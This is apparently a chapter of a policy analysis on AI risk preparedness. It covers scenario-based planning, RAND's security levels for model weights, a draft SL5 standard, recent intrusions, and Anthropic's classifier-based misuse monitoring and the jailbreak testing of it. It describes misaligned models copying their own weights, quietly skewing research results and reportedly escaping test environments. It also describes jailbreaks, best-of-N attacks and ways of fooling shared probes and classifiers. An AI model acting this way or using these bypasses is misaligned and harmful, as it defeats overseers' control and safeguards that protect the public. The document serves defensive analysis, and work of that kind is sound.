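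The team judged that governments could not count on improvising 12 of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyber threats (36%), where existing institutions can meet some of the need. More of the preparation for the less familiar hazards therefore has to start early.

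Scenarios within the same class differed about as much as the classes differed from each other, so how a crisis unfolds may matter as much to planners as the type of hazard involved.

All of these numbers are provisional, because the authors rated the capabilities themselves and no capability had more than two ratings. They also tried language models as raters, but say such ratings must first be checked against expert judgement. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would require several people to fill 1,820 cells with up to five ratings each. Even a complete table would show only what governments need, not what they already have, how to divide a budget or when to start spending.

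### The pandemic missing from Britain's plans

The choice of scenarios can decide which capabilities look useful. Before Covid-19, British risk assessments contained two main scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people, and an outbreak of any other new disease killed 200. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that never became a pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, calls the lack of a scenario for a pandemic caused by a new pathogen a fundamental error. A coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and the related disease MERS.

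Suppose officials had scored a national system for testing people and tracing their contacts. The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever anyone did, so the system would have scored badly in the influenza scenario. In the smaller outbreak, basic contact tracing was enough. A national system would therefore have looked like a waste of money in both scenarios, but adding one in which a coronavirus spread as widely as influenza could have made it look essential.

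Officials believed their plan was a general safeguard and described it as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but they had not worked out how it would apply to any pandemic other than flu. When Covid-19 arrived, the government in effect abandoned the plan and improvised a lockdown.

Testing plans against more scenarios might not have been enough. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the Inquiry that planning for influenza was a smaller mistake than planning to cope with mass deaths instead of preventing them. If he is right, officials could have added a dozen diseases and still tested only the same plans for coping. Such tests need as much variety in the options as in the scenarios.

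Scenarios also take time to write. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the Inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. This objection has some merit, since the AI pilot's team ran out of time after rating a fifth of its list. Hallett still recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios, including different scenarios for each kind of risk. The report also found that official documents had repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one, and the Inquiry was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

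### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

American planners had more scenarios, but most were terrorist attacks. In the years after the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security worked from 15 scenarios: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. According to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the department listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require, picked out about 300 critical ones, and identified 36 capabilities needed to perform them. Floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, were not among the 15, because the people who wrote the scenarios left out events that another scenario covered or that they thought responders were already well prepared for.

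Mengesha and colleagues cite this set as a warning, saying it skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's audit suggests the skew was milder. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were also useful in natural disasters and accidents, and department officials estimated that about 80% of the tasks would arise in any of the scenarios. Rescuers search a collapsed building in much the same way whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down. Of the six capabilities specific to terrorism, five concerned prevention. If AI crises are similar, measures for responding to harm should overlap more across hazards than measures for preventing it.

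However, the count of 30 depends partly on how capabilities are labelled. One capability combined the response to weapons of mass destruction with the response to ordinary chemical spills, and GAO reasoned that this made it an all-hazards capability by definition. "Institutional mobilisation" is also a broad label, which may partly explain its high score in the AI pilot. If a planner split it into narrower tasks, few of them might help in every scenario.

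A general list did not lead to general spending either. Almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for emergency services in 2005 went to programmes focused on terrorism, largely because laws and a presidential directive gave terrorism priority. Of 69 emergency departments GAO interviewed about their difficulties, 37 wanted more freedom to prepare for events more likely in their area.

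### What equal weights assume

The pilot gives every scenario the same weight to avoid forecasting, but this produces the same ranking as assuming that every scenario is equally likely. A capability that helped in all 12 of the American terrorist scenarios and nowhere else would score 0.80, and one that helped only in the three natural disasters would score 0.20. Merging the four chemical attacks into one scenario and the four biological attacks into another would change those scores to 0.67 and 0.33. Like minimax regret, the method is sensitive to how one counts.

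Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that unweighted scoring is "a stance and not neutrality", because the make-up of the library becomes a hidden weighting, but they argue that explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they want to avoid. Their library leans away from slow progress. When they compared it with five official British scenarios for AI in 2030, only 14% of it fitted "Slow Burn". Readers who expect slow progress should therefore put less trust in the ranking, though the method lets them see the scenarios, change the weights and run the scoring again.

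The two official reports differ on how much weight to give likelihood. GAO criticised the American department for continuing to hand out money without a solid framework based on risk, meaning both likelihood and consequences. Hallett wanted British planners to give likelihood less weight, since unlikely events also need plans. Both can be right, because the evidence differs between hazards. Department officials told GAO that they had long records and seasonal patterns for natural disasters but nothing similar for terrorism. A planner can reasonably weight floods by their frequency, but there is no such figure for a first AI-enabled biological attack.

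If one capability passes in every scenario where another does, and in some others too, it ranks at least as high however the scenarios are weighted. When only decisive effects counted, containing a deployment passed in about nine of the pilot's scenarios and institutional mobilisation passed in one. Mobilisation would rank higher only if its one scenario were not among those nine and were judged more likely than all nine combined.

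## Protecting model weights from theft

Containing a deployment was the capability that ranked first in the AI pilot when only decisive effects counted. It works only while someone responsible controls every copy of the model. A government can order a company to switch a model off, but the order doesn't affect a copy on a thief's servers. Weight security prevents such copies, so it protects the ability to switch a model off, along with most of the developer's other safeguards.

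### What a thief gains

A developer has no more control over a stolen copy of its model than over one it has published. The stolen copy keeps its refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but this offers little protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that anyone with the weights can often undo such training easily.

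Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only computers to run the model and the network's architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND puts the running cost at less than a cent per thousand words.

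One theft can therefore remove protections against biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all at once. In the earlier worked example, a filter lost half its value when half the expected harm came through stolen weights. Any other safeguard that works only on the developer's servers would lose the same share.

Protecting weights probably helps more against some hazards than others, though. States are the attackers best able to steal weights, and a state may want the model more for research or espionage than for making a pathogen. A small terrorist group might want to make a pathogen but could hardly break into a well-defended company. Its best chance of getting the model is probably for someone else to steal it and then publish it or lose control of it.

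### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. With the experts' help, it estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it counters. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

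| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for all work with weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
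| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks with no outside connection, two-person rule (from a 2026 draft standard) |

SL2 does not address insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does, partly by reducing the number of people who can access the weights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions.

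The hardware limit at SL4 works because a large model takes up terabytes while its answers are short. Suppose a model occupies 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second. That is enough for about 50 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second each. A thief who used all of that capacity would need more than six years to copy the weights. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous conversations would need about 20 megabytes a second, which would let the thief finish in 28 hours. The limit protects a model much better if only the developer's own staff use it than if it is open to the public.

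RAND's experts agreed more about the capabilities of criminals than about those of leading states, so the evidence for the top two levels is weaker. RAND also presents its lists as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

### Thefts and intrusions up to late 2026

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. One was Meta's language model LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023, and the other came from the French company Mistral. Both companies had already given the weights to selected outsiders, so nobody had to break in.

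In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that they guessed its location. Despite the word "leaked" in the title, they seem to have reached a hosted model, not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

In October, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic under its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages in less than 12 hours, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and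 IT systems.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026) reports more of Anthropic's account in *AI Startup Cathedral Says It Breached Anthropic's Internal Systems Within 12 Hours*. Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then got in through other suppliers' business tools. It did not reach the model weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with the models. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

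Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic accused it of overstating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The intrusion is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, since the attackers tried to get in directly and failed, but less so about other secrets, because the messages they reached included discussions of advanced models.

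The same month, according to Tangermann, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. TechSpot reported that he was an OpenAI engineer and that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. He has pleaded not guilty.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an intruder stealing the weights of a leading hosted model, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies with large security budgets have also lost secrets, as when criminals stole source code from Microsoft.

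The known incidents mostly involve weaknesses that RAND's lower and middle security levels address. SL2 already includes reviews of suppliers' security, and SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. A company worried by the events of 2026 can therefore take many useful measures before it reaches SL5.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is designed to defend against an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public. The draft covers only the measures that take longest to put in place.

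The first is an isolated network, with no internet connection, for training models and using them internally. It can link several sites, but only over encrypted lines. Each line has two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a hidden flaw.

This network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where systems can directly access the most sensitive weights. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails. Staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted disks. The bandwidth limit may rule out training a model across distant data centres, which normally exchange large amounts of data as they work. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether engineers could secure a long-distance link well enough to avoid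 this problem.

The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no ordinary windows or wireless devices. They do have shielding against stray radio signals, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest that governments may have to help.

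Hardware protections may take the longest to develop. The standard calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself. Current products do not meet it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers do not design commercial chips to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them while chipmakers are still designing the product.

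By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. This resembles the purchase in the worked example that cost 2 in advance and 6 after a warning. Preparing this way avoids some of the regret of operating at SL5 too early, but it is expensive because it includes things developers cannot add in six months, such as secure buildings.

The timetable may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models, if stolen, could help a rival state improve its own AI very quickly. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. If those forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 could be built before it is available.

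### When the thief is the model

A misaligned model might try to copy its own weights to servers outside its developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat, and write that defences against it "substantially overlap" with defences against states. This is the judgement of security specialists, not a test result. Their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, though the task force expects to add some.

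The claim that these protections pay off whichever dangerous capability appears is convincing for self-copying. A bandwidth limit slows every outgoing copy, whether a thief or the model sends it. A rule that two people must approve any transfer of weights also helps if the model has deceived one of them.

However, a model can do harm without moving its weights. Tangermann mentions that several leading AI companies admitted in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Encrypting the weights would not stop such an attack, but cutting the network connection could. The two measures are equally relevant to a foreign spy, but cutting the connection is more relevant to a misaligned model.

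Sabotage is even harder to prevent. The SL5 design lets models write and run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, because the network is meant for automated research. Vetting employees and locking the building would not stop a model from quietly skewing its results, since it would be misusing access that the developer deliberately gave it.

SL5 could slow down work on this hazard. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights, so under the draft they would have to work inside the enclaves. The draft forbids interactive coding there and requires every program to be tested and signed before it runs, which protects the weights but slows exploratory research.

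### Which levels are worth having in any case

SL1 and SL2 are probably no-regret in the strict sense for any company that sells access to a valuable model. They consist mostly of measures a careful technology company would take anyway, and they protect customers' data and trade secrets as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the two lowest levels of a parallel scale for protecting research ideas as industry best practice with little operational burden.

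SL3 costs more because it requires staff monitoring, elite outside testers and much tighter control over daily work with the weights. It also stops disgruntled employees and industrial spies, who threaten a company's commercial interests even if no model ever becomes dangerous. For a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, SL3 may well be worth the cost for that reason alone. A small company with a less valuable model might reasonably decide that it isn't.

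Companies have less commercial reason to reach SL4, because a foreign intelligence service that steals a model is less likely than a competitor to take their customers. Governments may therefore have to require or pay for this level. SL4 could still be a robust safeguard, since it would help if any of several hazards appeared.

SL5 would be the most regrettable choice if no hazard appeared. A developer would have shielded its buildings, restricted its staff and made research more cumbersome for models that did not need the protection. The air-gapped network is for internal work, so it also could not serve customers directly. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to be worth more than sales to customers at the stage they have in mind, which would make this restriction matter less, but that reasoning fails if research turns out to be hard to automate.

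For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society also ranked security measures by importance and by cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. None of the three was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. First on that list was a public collection of security guidance, specifications for simulated attacks and playbooks for responding to incidents. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells simulated attacks, so that item's high ranking deserves some caution.

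Google DeepMind matches the security of model weights to the danger a model poses. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. Its reasoning for the higher levels is that a thief could use these models to develop more powerful ones.

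If DeepMind is right, every hazard on its list calls for security of at least about SL2, and the need for anything higher depends partly on which capability arrives. But its recommendation for weapons looks low. As RAND defines it, SL2 does not protect against disgruntled employees or well-resourced terrorist groups, who are among the most important thieves to keep away from a model that could help make a biological weapon. DeepMind and the SL5 Task Force disagree about automated research, for which DeepMind recommends SL4 and the task force is designing SL5.

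### What weight security leaves open

Even perfect weight security does not stop customers from misusing a model through an ordinary account, or from using its answers to train an imitation of it, a technique called distillation. RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model, and the only defences against it are limits on what users can ask and see.

A rival can also steal the ideas behind a model and train its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a year's worth of stolen ideas could help a rival as much as tripling its supply of chips. The rival would still need its own computing power and data, so stolen ideas are less immediately dangerous than stolen weights in the hands of a small group.

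Ideas are much harder to contain than weights. An engineer cannot memorise terabytes of weights but can explain a new training method in conversation. Ideas also sit in documents, code and chat messages, including the kind Cathedral reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which ideas can leak, and recommend dividing projects so that few people know the whole method. At the top two levels, protecting ideas would interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because it restricts travel and conversation among researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might sensibly choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

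### How soon open-weight models catch up

The remaining limit is that another developer may publish a comparable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the most recent estimate of how long this takes. It measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of AI performance. By this measure, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out in November. The gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

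The gap seems larger in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's estimates overlap with that range.

| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
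| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure real ability better. The true gap could therefore be longer than three months.

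Weight security therefore mainly delays misuse. It keeps the newest models from attackers, but they can still remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which can already do damage. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

The delay is still useful. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. If hacking ability doubles every five months, as Fist and colleagues estimate, a gap of six or seven months is more than one doubling. Raschka measures the gap from public release and notes that companies may reach the same scores earlier in private, so a thief who stole an unreleased model might gain more than three months.

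When to start switching on SL5 depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the developer's own. The switch could take six months, even for a developer that had done all the advance work. If the developer waited until a dangerous capability appeared, someone might publish a comparable open-weight model before the new protections were working. SL5 would then come too late to keep that capability from spreading, though it could still protect the next model.

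## Monitoring for misuse

Customers can misuse even a well-guarded model through ordinary accounts, so a developer that hosts its model also has to monitor how they use it. Real monitoring systems combine the log and the filter described in the opening section, so a developer facing a new hazard can keep some parts but has to rebuild others.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows where that line falls. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered a model of this class so disruptive that only a handful of organisations could use it, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted users, but Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) and the development of the most advanced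 AI models.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer uses Fable 5 as a coding agent and tells it to break into a company's payment server. Anthropic stores the request and the model's output for 30 days. While the model works, a probe reads its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe screens all traffic, which takes little extra compute because the model already computes those numbers.

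According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the probe passes anything suspicious to a second language model trained to recognise harmful hacking. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests, and the user sees a notice. Outside software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal by default, with a category giving the reason, though its developers can choose to have blocked requests handed over automatically.

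A block doesn't show whether the customer is a criminal or a security tester with the server owner's permission. Automated systems therefore also search stored traffic for patterns. If they flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

The company can then close accounts, warn victims and publish what it found. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. Anthropic also promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the American government its threat reports before publishing them.

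| Step | Carries over to a new hazard | Needs new work for each hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage, deletion rules, records of who looked | Little, unless the harm develops over more than 30 days |
| Classifier | Two-stage design, training software | Definition of harm, training examples, expert testing |
| Block or hand-over | Routing, notices to users | Tolerance for false alarms, check that the older model is safe |
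| Human review | Reviewers, case records, access controls | Expertise to recognise the harm |
| Account action and reports | Power to close accounts, contacts in government | Contacts in the affected field, such as public health |

The check on the older model is easy to overlook. Handing a question about viruses to Opus 4.8 is safe only if Opus 4.8 is much worse at virology. Anthropic later replaced it with the stronger Opus 5, and each replacement requires a new check for every hazard.

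### From chemical weapons to hacking

Anthropic researchers introduced the design in January 2025 in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with, had a language model generate example conversations to match, and trained classifiers on the examples. The main tests concerned chemical weapons, but in principle a developer could cover another hazard by writing a new constitution and repeating the process.

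The first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A new version in January 2026 cut the extra computation to about 1%, largely by screening exchanges with a lightweight probe and running the full check only on those the probe flags. If a full check adds 24% to the computation for an exchange and the probe flags only 3% of exchanges, full checks add an average of 0.7%. The lower overhead makes it easier to monitor for another hazard, since several probes can read the same activations.

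Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber classifiers on this design, and the new work was in the training material. Staff collected examples of harmful hacking conversations and altered them to imitate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Automated attackers then generated more examples. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

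OpenAI reused its design in much the same way. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that compares them with a list of biological threats. Its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes the same two stages for cybersecurity, with a list of cyber threats. Two companies have therefore reused the design, although that alone doesn't show how much work it saved either of them.

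### Deciding what counts as harm

Much of the work that does not carry over consists of deciding what to block. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides hacking into four categories:

- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that attackers and security professionals both do, such as testing a network by breaking into it.
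- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as scanning systems that are open to the public.
- **Benign:** ordinary protective work, such as fixing known bugs.

Anthropic intends to block the first two categories entirely. It also blocks a large share of the third as a "safety margin", so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

These categories are of little use in biology. A break-in can be legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it, but nobody can give similar permission for a pathogen. Harmless and harmful work can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone who understands both medicine and weapons has to tell the two kinds of work apart, and a security engineer probably can't.

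Definitions also go out of date. Fable 5 is supposed to refuse to find software vulnerabilities only when other widely available models could not easily find them. Whenever a competitor releases a better model, Anthropic loses its reason to block some of what it blocks. Ratings on the company's draft scale for jailbreaks also change over time. A jailbreak that exposed Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, would have been rated serious in December 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

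The scale could be partly reusable. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria could also apply to a jailbreak for biology, although biologists would have to write the scoring guide.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic wanted the cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, which would leave time to notice the attack and respond. It did not expect them to be unbreakable. It was most worried about a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all harmful tasks at once.

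| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier method | An attack on a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks |
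| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreaks |

AISI's result is the most worrying because its testers got so far so quickly and were still working when the model came out. AISI warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time it took, since it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period. The bug bounties are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Participants had no direct programming access, so they could not run large automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. In the public contest, they attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5.

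In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker that could rewind got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. The classifiers were also good at recognising sustained hacking. They flagged 407 of 410 runs on one set of exercises in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. A user who needs only a few turns of help may therefore finish before being flagged.

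Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led the government to force the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do everything the report described and considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding more often. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong.

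Almost none of this testing would show whether Anthropic's biology classifier works. Biologists would have to write realistic tasks and judge whether the answers were dangerous. The attack methods might carry over better, which is a drawback of shared designs. A general way to fool a probe and the classifier behind it could weaken the filters for several hazards at once. An analyst who treats those filters as independent would then overestimate the protection.

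### How often the classifiers fired

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes harmful and harmless requests, and the rate differs widely between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a fallback rate of 100% on one programming benchmark, ProgramBench. The safeguards also prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Some organisations also withheld private questions because Anthropic would have stored them.

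False alarms matter even if each one is minor, because serious misuse is so rare that they can far outnumber real cases. Suppose one session in 100,000 is a serious attempt to cause harm, and the classifiers catch every one but also flag 4% of harmless sessions. A million sessions would then produce ten real cases and about 40,000 false alarms. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each would need more than 3,300 hours. The developer would have to let software sort the flags first, and reviewers would see only a fraction of them.

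Each additional hazard monitored means more harmless sessions are flagged, even when the monitoring machinery is shared. If four classifiers each flag a different 1% of harmless sessions, users lose the better model in 4% of those sessions. A fifth classifier would add another 1%, even if it cost little to build. A developer that adds a filter for every conceivable hazard could end up with a model that is irritating to use.

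Anthropic tried to avoid this problem with its fourth classifier and made things worse. It wanted to stop other developers from using Fable 5 to speed up work on frontier models that might lack comparable safeguards. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the safeguard changed their prompts or adjusted the model to make it less helpful. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

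After an angry reaction, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible, as it was for the other three subjects. The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to block more to be as strong as a hidden one. Anthropic accepted more false alarms to be open with users. Mowshowitz thinks the reversal was right, because many more than 0.03% of users would have worried that the model was secretly working against them.

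### Rewriting the biology rules

For its first two months, Fable 5 handed almost all biology questions to an older model. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but no longer trusted that to be enough. Mythos 5 predicted how changes to a harmless virus would affect the assembly of its outer shell better than specialised software did. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

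Anthropic started with a very broad filter, which let it release the model for everything the filter didn't cover. The company estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter made the model less useful to students, doctors, and people asking about their lab results, as well as to biologists.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. They then checked that it still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research. The rest of the system, including the routing and the notices, could stay the same.

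The improvement is large, but the figure covers only one kind of error. Anthropic did not report how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one. If it misses more, some of the 85% came from accepting more risk. But the earlier filter caught nearly everything to do with biology, so most of what it stopped was probably harmless.

The change did little for professional scientists. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. This is the best argument against the filter, because curing diseases is among the main benefits Anthropic hopes to get from AI. The average fallback rate of 5% understates the effect on a vaccine researcher whose questions are blocked all day.

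Mowshowitz replies that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 with filters was Opus 4.8 for everyone, all the time. This is a good answer for a programmer who occasionally asks about biology, but not for the vaccine researcher, who gets Opus 4.8 either way. The researcher's only real remedy is a way to prove who they are, which Anthropic plans to offer through vetted access.

### Privacy and surveillance

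Anthropic already kept the conversations of ordinary consumers, so the 30-day rule mainly affected organisations that had arranged for it to store nothing, many of them in regulated industries. Banks and hospitals hold records they may not be allowed to share, and many found it hard to use a model under that rule.

The argument for keeping the data is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping one will work. Each request looks like an ordinary failed attempt. Comparing them makes the attack obvious, but a system can't do that if it deletes each exchange immediately.

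In September 2026, Anthropic gave in to its business customers and dropped a data retention requirement, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement that lets a company store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still analyses a rolling window of traffic, but the alerts go to the customer's staff and nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

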